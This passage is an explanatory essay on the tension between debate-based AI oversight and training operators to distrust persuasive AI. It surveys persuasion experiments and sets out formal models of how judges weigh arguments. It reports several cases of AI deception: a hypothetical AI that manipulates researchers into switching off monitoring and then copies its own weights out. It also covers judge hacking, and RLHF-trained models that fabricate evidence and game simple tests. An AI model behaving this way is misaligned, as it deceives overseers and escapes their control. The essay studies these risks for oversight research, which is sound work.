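# Training Operators to Discount Persuasive AI and Its Conflict with Oversight by Debate

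## Debate, operator training and the point where they conflict

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

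Operator training is a safeguard against a different danger, which is that a persuasive enough AI system might talk an operator into something disastrous. An operator is a person who works with the system and can grant it access, approve its actions or change its safeguards. Several authors therefore want operators to learn not to trust what the system tells them.

Debate works only if the better argument sways the judge. An operator trained not to be swayed by an AI's arguments may therefore make a poor judge, and the same person may well hold both jobs. How serious the conflict is depends on what the training teaches, and proposals for such training tend to be vague about that. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains debate judges to discount persuasiveness and then measures their accuracy. The available evidence comes from formal models, debates with judges who lacked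 this training, and jurors and news readers who were taught scepticism, so any answer rests partly on inference.

### Work that nobody can check

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk on research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of asking a language model to propose molecules worth exploring as drugs for a new disease. The model might combine information well enough to do this better than any human, in which case no chemist could verify the list by redoing the work. Bowman said that a tentative answer of unknown reliability is pretty useless here.

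Developers commonly steer language models with human feedback. People rate outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that this may become hard once AI systems match or exceed human abilities on many tasks, because people will struggle to judge the systems' actions efficiently. Scalable oversight refers to methods people or weaker models use to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

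### One question under debate and under consultancy

Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One AI agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and another, Bob, proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge now leans towards Alaska. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

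The judge never gets a full list of considerations, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The debate follows a single line of attack and reply, and an agent who abandons it loses. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she concedes that Bali beats Alaska. The judge's feeling of certainty during the debate is also a very poor guide to the right answer, since the judge felt sure of Bali after the opening answers and of Alaska one statement later. A judge who stopped listening after the passport objection would book Alaska for a bad reason.

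The verdict then becomes a training signal. The game is zero-sum, and each agent learns to maximise its chance of winning. In Bowman's version, the judge reports how confident it is in each answer. If the judge is 75% confident in Alice's answer, Alice receives a small positive reward and Bob a small negative one, and reinforcement learning adjusts the models to argue more often in ways that earned reward. After training, users can skip the debate and take the opening answer. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. A human judge's habits of weighing arguments, good or bad, would then influence debates that the judge never reads.

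In later experiments, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models argue about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Following these experiments, persuasiveness can be defined as the tendency of an argument or debater to win a judge's agreement, whether or not the conclusion is true. Khan and colleagues measured it by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer, averaged over both assignments of sides so that no debater gains an advantage from having the easier answer. Other researchers measure how far a judge's beliefs change. Judges were more accurate when debaters had higher win rates, which bears on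 any plan to discount persuasiveness.

Consultancy is the one-sided comparison to debate. In the vacation example, a single AI, the consultant, must argue for Alaska. The judge can question it, and its replies will sound helpful but all favour Alaska. If the judge worries about the passport, the consultant will agree that passports are a serious worry, and will mention expedited service only if the judge asks about it. The judge then accepts or rejects Alaska, and in training the consultant would be rewarded if the judge accepted. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback.

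In consultancy experiments, the consultant usually defends the wrong answer half of the time and no opponent can object, so some wariness is plainly sensible for the judge. The case for wariness is much less obvious in a debate, where an opposing debater has a strong incentive to point out errors.

### Why the truthful side should win

Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. If one debater lies, the other should be able to find the weak point more easily than the liar can cover it up. Lying then loses debates, so training eliminates it. Irving and colleagues hoped that at equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, both would "tell the truth in the most convincing manner possible". Under the original proposal, judges would also vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie, according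 to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

Irving and colleagues called the assumption an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting, and it can fail in known ways. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points to debates in which a misleading argument lets a compelling lie beat the correct answer. The worst known case is the obfuscated argument, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains as one a dishonest debater builds so that the opponent can do no better than guess where the flaw is. The opponent may well know that the conclusion is false but still be unable to show the judge where the argument goes wrong.

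The judge can fail too. Bowman worried about blind spots, which are topics or types of argument on which people keep making the same mistakes however often a trainer corrects them. Debaters trained on such a judge's verdicts may learn judge hacking, which means winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), reports a crude example in which a model that argued without an opponent began adding remarks such as "The judge is convinced" to its own answers.

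These failures give a judge grounds for distrust. But debate's founding assumption also depends on the judge responding to refutations. Bob's refutation reduces Alice's chance of winning only if the judge gives it weight, so if the judge discounts refutations, Alice has little to lose by lying.

A related scheme, the prover-verifier game, trains scepticism directly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a strong model, the prover, write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, score each one between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be correct. The prover was rewarded most for correct and convincing solutions when its role was "helpful", and for wrong and convincing ones when its role was "sneaky". Between rounds, they trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, with the right answers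 supplied. The aim was a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution that a comparable deceptive prover can write (soundness). The verifier sees one solution at a time, so the set-up is closer to consultancy than to debate. Its training objective is instructive because it counts rejecting a correct solution as an error, just as it does accepting a wrong one. A verifier that rejected everything would meet the soundness goal but be useless, because it would never accept a correct solution.

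### What operators would learn

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest proposal for operator training. Employees of a leading AI company who use the company's own model at work would learn to recognise bribes, threats, persuasion and deception. Trainers would also tell them not to trust the AI system, to report suspected manipulation, and to talk to colleagues and superiors before making any important decision about what the system may do or access.

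The authors worry about losing control of the model. In one of their scenarios, an AI that helps with safety research builds a record of useful work, then asks for broader access, saying this will speed up safety breakthroughs. When researchers hesitate to switch off monitoring, it asks whether its track record doesn't show good faith. Eventually they give it access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and it copies itself to a server outside the company. No single request sounds absurd, so the authors want employees prepared in advance. They had not tested whether the preparation works.

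*Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) tested a three-minute lesson that taught people to frame a problem and sketch their own solution before consulting an AI, and to check important AI output against independent sources before acting on it. Aydin randomly assigned 151 Americans to this lesson or to one on passwords, backups and software updates. On an 18-item test, the group given the AI lesson scored 65.3% and the other group 57.4%. The items included spotting phishing messages that an AI might have written and choosing suitable ways to verify a message. People could earn marks on such items just by being suspicious, so the higher score doesn't show whether the group given the AI lesson would still accept a sound argument from an AI.

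A forum post, *Methods of defense against AGI manipulation*, calls for mandatory training in critical thinking and in resistance to flattery, with the goal of "a basic immunity to manipulation". Trainees could resist manipulation and still be open to argument if they can tell the two apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest reasons that the person can endorse, but it notes that researchers disagree about how to separate them in practice.

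### Four meanings of "discount persuasive arguments"

If a trainer tells operators to discount persuasive arguments from an AI, they could reasonably interpret this in at least four ways, which would lead them to judge debates quite differently.

The bluntest reading of the training is general discounting, which means giving less weight to everything a persuasive AI says, including its evidence. On its face, this conflicts with debate, because both debaters are AI systems and a judge who gives less weight to both stays closer to their initial belief. When Carro and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar technologies, accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Someone who gave the debaters no weight would have stayed at 41.3%. General discounting also weakens the debaters' training. Suppose, for illustration, that a debater's reward is the judge's confidence in its answer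 minus one half. A judge who is 75% confident in the honest side gives rewards of +0.25 and −0.25. If general discounting lowers that confidence to 55%, the rewards shrink to +0.05 and −0.05, which still favor the honest debater but much less strongly.

Another trainee might conclude that the more persuasive side deserves less trust than its opponent, reasoning that a very convincing AI is probably trying to deceive. This conflicts directly with debate, because Irving and colleagues hoped for agents that tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and this judge would penalise them for it. If the penalty is large enough to change the verdict, the rewards are reversed and training favours the side that argues worse.

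Selective discounting is a more careful reading, in which the judge gives less weight to style, confidence and unchecked assertion, and full weight to evidence that someone has checked. It does not appear to conflict with debate, and debate researchers already build some of it in. Khan and colleagues required their judges to ignore unverified quotations. Bowman wanted judges to feel free to answer 50-50 even when one debater had clearly performed better, if that debater had not made a complete case. Another forum post, *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI*, distinguishes symmetric persuasion techniques, which persuade people of truths and falsehoods about equally well, from asymmetric ones, which work much better for truths. Selective discounting is an attempt to ignore only the symmetric techniques. But real arguments are not already sorted into what to discount and what to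 credit. Bob's remark about expedited passport service, for example, is an unchecked assertion until somebody looks it up, yet the outcome of the vacation debate depends on it.

Finally, an operator might adopt a rule never to take certain actions, whatever the argument. The rule restricts what operators do, not what they believe, so an operator can find a case for switching off monitoring convincing, say so, and still refuse. *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, a security practitioner's essay, favours this sort of remedy. Security staff used to tell colleagues to be suspicious of links and attachments that they needed for their work. The essay calls this an old mistake of security training and recommends escalation procedures and engineering controls instead. Fixed rules do not conflict with debates about what is true, but they do limit debates about what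 to do, because the operator must refuse a forbidden action even when it would be right.

### One person in both roles

Irving and colleagues meant debate to cover proposed actions as well as questions. For a system that acts in the world, they envisioned one debate per action during training. In a debate over whether an AI agent should get write access to a company server, a judge who also controls the server can train the debaters and grant the agent access with the same verdict.

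Even where the two decisions are separate, the same staff may both rate a model's answers and approve its requests. The two reasons *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI* gives for people to detect manipulation match these roles: judges should avoid rewarding manipulative behaviour, and operators should block takeover attempts that work through manipulated humans.

Advice to businesses already combines operator training with debate. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from MIT's business school, reports researchers' recommendations that companies train employees to recognise an AI's persuasive tactics and also run "judge agents", AI systems that criticise other AI output and raise counterpoints. An employee who follows this advice has to resist one AI's arguments while staying open to another's. Dassanayake and colleagues come close to the same combination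 when they suggest that a suspicious employee ask the AI for the other side of the argument, which is a request for something like a debate. This helps only if the employee is willing to weigh the reply.

Operators and judges differ most in the consequences of their mistakes. An operator who wrongly refuses a request usually causes a delay, but one who wrongly grants it may let the model out. For a judge, wrongly rejecting an answer does damage as well as wrongly accepting one, because it teaches the model that correct answers are not rewarded.

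### Ten true claims and ten false ones

Two quantities help distinguish the roles. Discrimination is how well a judge tells true claims from false ones. Response bias is how readily a judge accepts or rejects claims in general, whether they are true or false. Each hypothetical judge below hears an AI argue for ten true claims and ten false ones.

| Judge | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts out of 20 |
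|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| More reluctant to accept anything | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| Better at telling true from false | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |

After training, the reluctant judge accepts half as many false claims but rejects two more true ones, so the number of correct verdicts is unchanged. If a course tested people only on false claims, its results would look like a clear success.

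Psychologists usually measure discrimination with d′, which is the share of true claims accepted minus the share of false claims accepted, after each share is converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. Before training, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. For the reluctant judge it is 0.25 − (−0.84), which is the same, because only the response bias has changed. For the judge who got better at telling true claims from false ones, it is about 1.7.

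An operator guarding a model's weights might reasonably settle for being hard to persuade, but a judge whose verdicts train a model needs to tell sound arguments from misleading ones. The table fits consultancy better than debate, though, because a debate judge who doubts everything still has two answers to choose between, and will either give a verdict near 50-50 or fall back on prior opinion.

Whether extra reluctance would help or hurt a real judge depends on which errors that judge makes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sorted AI judges' errors into wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. In 14 of 20 experimental conditions, wrong answers accepted made up at least 70% of the errors. A modest increase in reluctance could make judges in those conditions more accurate, even if they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But in one pairing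 of weak models, the errors were split roughly evenly in every format, so more reluctance would mostly replace one kind of error with the other.

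## Why operators are told to distrust persuasive AI

Most of the evidence for making operators harder to persuade comes from experiments in which one AI argues for a position and nobody argues back. These experiments resemble consultancy more than debate, and their participants are students and paid survey takers, not staff who can switch off a model's monitoring. Applying the results to operators is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because the effects are large and appear on subjects as different as British policy and physics puzzles.

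### AI against practised human persuaders

Operators already deal with persuasive people, and might need no special preparation for AI if it argued no better than a good salesperson. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a person. The table gives the shifts in agreement relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

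| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. No layperson or debater had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

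Operators do damage through their actions, so a further experiment that measured what people did with real money is perhaps more relevant. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving a few pence to charity is still a much smaller decision than giving an AI write access to a server.

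When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about public opinion but much less so about operators, because an operator who grants access during a conversation acts before the effect has had months to fade.

### What the AI lost when it slowed down

To find out where the AI's lead came from, the researchers first tried to make the human debaters better. They gave 43 of them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. On a like-for-like estimate, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, though the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

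They then made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, but the restricted version averaged 55 words and took about a minute and a half. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it changed minds about as much as they did (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned dropped by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood dropped by roughly half as much. Across 13 groups of human persuaders and versions of the AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Length, speed and number of claims changed together, so the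 experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one. But the most natural reading is that much of the AI's advantage came from supplying more information.

This is a problem for general discounting, which would also discount the information that made the AI persuasive. How much harm this does depends on why making many claims persuades people, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine. If people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, teaching operators to ignore length would do little harm. But each claim may persuade a little on its merits, and then the same training would lead operators to discard useful facts. Or a longer list may just be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular listener finds compelling.

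It also depends on whether the information is true, which participants judged badly. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

### False claims persuade about as well as true ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments that measured the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy directly. The researchers had 19 language models argue about politics with 76,977 British adults, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Instructing a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. For the most persuasive models, the same instruction also lowered the share of accurate claims. Under that instruction, the March 2025 version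 of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, of which 78% were accurate.

In round numbers, listeners heard at least 15 accurate and 9 inaccurate claims, instead of at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate, so accurate claims roughly doubled while inaccurate ones roughly quadrupled. This only weakly supports training operators to trust an AI less the more persuasive it is, because most of the model's claims were still accurate. Lying also doesn't seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues took this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of whatever makes a model more persuasive.

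Those were political opinions, many of which have no correct answer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied beliefs that were nearly all false. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned an AI to argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference in size was small enough to be due to chance. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it. Standard GPT-4o, which has safeguards, had similar effects.

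The researchers then instructed the standard model to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when arguing against a conspiracy theory hardly changed, but its effect when arguing for one fell to about 4.6 points, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. The remaining effect is a problem for selective discounting, because a model can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context or arranging facts to suggest something false. An operator who checked every claim and fully trusted the accurate ones could still end up with a false belief.

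The experiments also suggest a risk in teaching people to discount everything an AI says. After a model had argued for a conspiracy, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy then fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Participants who had learned to discount AI arguments in general would presumably have given the rebuttal little weight too. The comparison with debate is imperfect, because nobody tells a debate judge which side was lying.

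Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it argued. For each standard deviation of extra trust, the gap between the effects of arguing for and against a conspiracy widened by 5.4 points. This is a correlation, so lowering someone's trust might not make them harder to persuade. If it does, they would be less swayed by corrections as well as by false claims.

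### When being convinced tells a person nothing

The best argument for discounting what a persuasive AI says comes from experiments using questions with known answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had them discuss five of their answers with GPT-4.5. On the last question, the model always argued against the student's answer, which made it right about half the time. In the first experiment, students switched to the model's answer in 76% of cases when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference easily explained by chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. Over four experiments, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people had been very confident of their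 own answer beforehand.

Suppose a person faces such an AI and at first thinks it equally likely to be right or wrong. After it convinces them, the probability that it is right is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.82), or about 48%, so the fact that it convinced them is no evidence that it is right.

This does not mean the person should reject what the AI says. The figure is only 48% because the researchers made the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. If an AI gives the right answer nine times out of ten, and its arguments are just as convincing when it is wrong, the same calculation gives 89%, which is almost exactly its track record. The sensible policy would be to ignore how convincing the AI sounds and rely on how often it has been right. An operator who trusted the AI less because it was convincing would discard good advice. The calculation does not apply to debate, where an opponent can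 respond.

### Training that may make wrong answers more convincing

In all of these experiments, somebody told the AI what to argue for. But a model trained on human feedback may learn judge hacking without being told to, so operators may have reason to distrust even an assistant that nobody has asked to persuade them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human judgment. The researchers noticed that people usually tried only a couple of simple tests on a program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Paid evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, with three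 minutes for each answer or ten for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on human verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

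Training hardly improved the models' correctness. The question-answering model became better at making up evidence, including statistics that evaluators found authoritative, and at arguing consistently for wrong answers. Evaluators of the programming model could write and run their own tests, and did so slightly more thoroughly after training, but some faulty programs passed every test they wrote. This result is more troubling because selective discounting relies on such checks, and the model seems to have learned what people were likely to check.

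These figures may be unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead. So operators have a reason in principle to be wary of models trained on approval, but the numbers in the table are not a sound basis for estimating how wary they should be.

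### Safeguards that change what operators believe

The forum post that separated symmetric persuasion techniques from asymmetric ones gives the fullest plan for teaching people to recognise manipulation. Developers would first train an AI to persuade people of both truths and falsehoods. Another AI would study the results and describe the techniques in terms people can recognise, such as using a word in two subtly different senses within an argument. Staff would learn to spot these techniques with help from narrow "detector" models. The persuader would then have to find new techniques, which the detectors would be trained to recognise in turn. Developers would never deploy the persuader. Eventually an operator might learn from a detector that, in similar conversations, deceptive AIs used a certain kind of argument three times as often as truthful ones.

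An operator needs a ratio like that to know how much to discount. If the ratio is one to one, the technique is symmetric, and the operator should ignore it rather than count it against the AI. A course that taught people to recognise techniques but left out the ratios could easily end up teaching general suspicion.

A serious objection to the plan is that it would give people powerful methods of manipulation. One commenter compared it to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The post also concedes that the worst manipulation techniques may be too complicated or context-dependent for the approach to help.

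The post that called for "a basic immunity to manipulation" proposes supplementing its training with a filter that removes emotional appeals and attempts to create fear, guilt or urgency. The experiments suggest that this filter would not remove the main source of persuasion. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, models that appealed to people's moral values were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade, and models that supplied facts were the most persuasive. But Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. An AI that works with the same operator for months would have many chances to flatter, so the filter might still be worth having.

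European law is milder. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, known as automation bias. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

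People can know that they tend to rely too much on AI and still follow an argument well enough to judge a debate. But the rule may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The same 2026 amendments also softened a broader duty to educate staff. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support it. They must still ensure that people who oversee high-risk systems are competent.

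### Safeguards that limit what operators can do

Another set of proposals is based on the possibility, estimated at 45%, that neither people nor software can easily detect manipulation. If so, teaching staff to spot manipulation will fail, and a developer would do better to make sure the people who talk to the AI have little they could give it.

The main recommendation is a dedicated job, the "model whisperer". Only whisperers would talk to a newly trained system. They would work in pairs, and they could not write code for the company's infrastructure or change anyone's access permissions. The company would never move them to a job that involves the model's weights. Someone else could withdraw the model from use in under a minute. In the scenario from Dassanayake and colleagues, where an AI uses persuasion to gain access to its own weights, a whisperer might believe everything the AI said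 about safety breakthroughs and still be unable to help it.

The post that called for "basic immunity" also includes rules of this kind. Two operators would work on the same question and record their findings separately, so that disagreements show up. A panel would discuss every proposal from the AI before anyone acted on it, and staff would rotate every two or three months. These rules don't require operators to doubt good arguments, and the panel only works if its members are willing to be persuaded by them.

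Some proposals limit the conversation itself, which makes them harder to classify. Whisperers would exchange less than one message every four minutes and take an hour's break after each hour. The other post caps sessions at 30 minutes and daily use at two hours. The experiment with the slowed-down AI offers some support for such limits, since restricting the length and speed of its messages reduced its effect by 4.2 points. But the restricted AI made about a third as many factual claims, so a limit that protects an operator from being overwhelmed could leave a judge without the facts needed to decide.

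Both posts also suggest having a weaker model rephrase everything the AI writes before the operator sees it. This would automate selective discounting by removing the style and keeping the content. It might work well for simple advice, but with a subtle argument there is an obvious risk that the weaker model would lose the step the conclusion depends on.

### Warnings are a weak defence

Many employers will probably do less than any of this and only warn staff that AI can be wrong and that they should think critically. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues received almost exactly that warning in their instructions. When nobody told them which answers were right, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

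Feedback on the correct answers helped much more. With it, people followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Scalable oversight, however, is meant for questions on which nobody can readily provide such feedback. The students may also have learned general discounting more than better judgment. In the first experiment, true claims fared worse relative to false ones when the assistant had always been wrong than when it had always been right. This effect appeared in how far students' confidence moved but not clearly in which answer they chose, and Jones and colleagues advise caution about this result.

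Better training may protect people more than a warning does. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that students who have been fooled by an AI will resist it better than students who have only heard that it makes mistakes, though he says that nobody has tested this for AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a role-playing exercise made people harder for an AI to persuade. Another option is to rely less on what people remember from a course. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a separate AI that oversees the conversation and leaves the decision to the user. The user would need to trust this second AI, so a course that taught distrust of all AI would undermine this safeguard too.

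## What formal models say about a judge who discounts

General discounting reduces the weight a judge gives to both sides of a debate. The two reductions cancel out, but only if the judge has no information besides the arguments.

### A judge with impressions of their own

The following model is only an illustration, with round numbers that come from no experiment. The judge sides with the truth whenever D is positive, where

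D = aV + kR + b

V is the true side's lead in evidence, and R is its lead in rhetoric, meaning style, fluency and confidence. The weights a and k measure how strongly the judge responds to each. The last term, b, covers impressions that carry no information about the answer, such as the judge's fondness for warm places in a debate about vacations. V, R and b are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. V averages 1 because the true side usually has better evidence, while R and b average 0.

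D then has a mean of a and a variance of a² + k² + 1. The judge is right with probability Φ(a/√(a² + k² + 1)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula also applies when a is negative, meaning the judge counts good evidence against the side that presents it.

| Judge | a | k | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 1 | 1 | 71.8% | 76.0% |
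| General discounting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 65.8% | 76.0% |
| Selective discounting | 1 | 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Sides against the more persuasive debater | −1 | −1 | 28.2% | 24.0% |

Without b, the judge's stray impressions, halving both weights halves D but doesn't change its sign, so discounting both sides equally changes no verdict. With b, halving the weights leaves the stray impressions at full strength, and they account for two thirds of the variation in D instead of one third. A judge who gave the arguments no weight would do no better than chance. A judge who doubled both weights would reach 74.8% accuracy, so the way to counter stray impressions in this model is to give both sides' arguments more weight.

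Selective discounting does best, but a real course would probably also reduce the judge's weight on evidence, a. If the course completely removed the response to rhetoric, the trained judge would still be more accurate than the untrained one as long as a stayed above 0.71. If a fell to 0.5, accuracy would be 67.3%, which is lower than the untrained judge's.

The result also depends on rhetoric being uninformative. If the true side led in rhetoric by more than about 0.22 on average, a judge who ignored rhetoric would do worse than one who gave everything full weight. Irving and colleagues hoped for convincing truth-tellers, who would give the true side such a lead. Experiments would need to test whether real debates look like that, and debaters who train against a judge may change R.

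### When impressions lean the wrong way

So far the judge's impressions have been as likely to help as to hurt. If the winner of each debate scores 1 and the loser scores −1, the honest side averages 0.44 per debate with a judge who gives full weight and 0.32 with one who discounts by half. Training still favours honesty. The main drawback of general discounting here is that it would take about twice as many debates to show, with the same statistical confidence, that honesty wins more often than it loses.

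A shared misconception is more serious. Suppose judges lean towards the false answer on some topic, so that b averages −0.75. They still reach the right verdict 55.7% of the time if they give the arguments full weight, but only 41.9% of the time if they give them half weight. At half weight, the honest side loses most debates, so training on the verdicts teaches the debaters to lie about this topic, and training on more debates would reinforce the lying.

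Such topics exist, since participants in the experiments by Carro and colleagues did slightly worse than guessing before the debates. A debate can also help most on these topics, because a judge who is already right doesn't need one.

### A threshold for a single AI

In consultancy the judge hears no opposing case, so they have to compare the one argument with a standard. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate discrimination from response bias, treats this standard as a threshold. Suppose the apparent strength of arguments averages 0.5 for true claims and 0 for false ones, with a variance of 1. The judge accepts a claim if its argument is stronger than the threshold. Half of the claims are true, and accepting a false one counts as a loss of 10, while rejecting a true one counts as a loss of 1.

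| Threshold | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Correct verdicts | Expected loss per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 2.21 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 40% | 59% | 1.43 |
| Accept nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |

An operator who raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 gets no better at telling true claims from false ones and gives slightly fewer correct verdicts, but cuts the expected loss by more than a third. This trade-off is worthwhile for someone approving an AI's requests for access.

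It is not the best one available, though. Accepting is worthwhile only if a claim is at least ten times as likely to be true as false, which in this example requires an apparent strength of about 4.9. Fewer than one true claim in 100,000 is that strong. An operator who distinguishes true claims from false ones this poorly, and whose mistakes are this harmful, would do better to always refuse than to weigh arguments with any amount of scepticism.

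If the same person's verdicts also train the AI, it earns a reward whenever the judge accepts its claim. At a threshold of 0.25, a true claim is about 20 percentage points more likely than a false one to earn the reward. At 0.75 the gap is 17 points, and most true claims earn nothing. Accepting no claims protects the operator best, but it reduces the gap to zero, so the AI learns nothing about truth.

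*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* defends strict judges on the grounds that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This is a fair point about consultancy and about the paper's own format, in which the proposer and the critic can both win. But in a zero-sum debate, any reward the judge withholds from the honest side goes to the dishonest side, so neither error is the cautious one. The paper's experiments also show that judging can improve in a way that moving the judge's threshold cannot achieve. In three of five model pairings, adding a critic reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left rejection of right answers roughly unchanged.

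### Sceptical buyers and competing sellers

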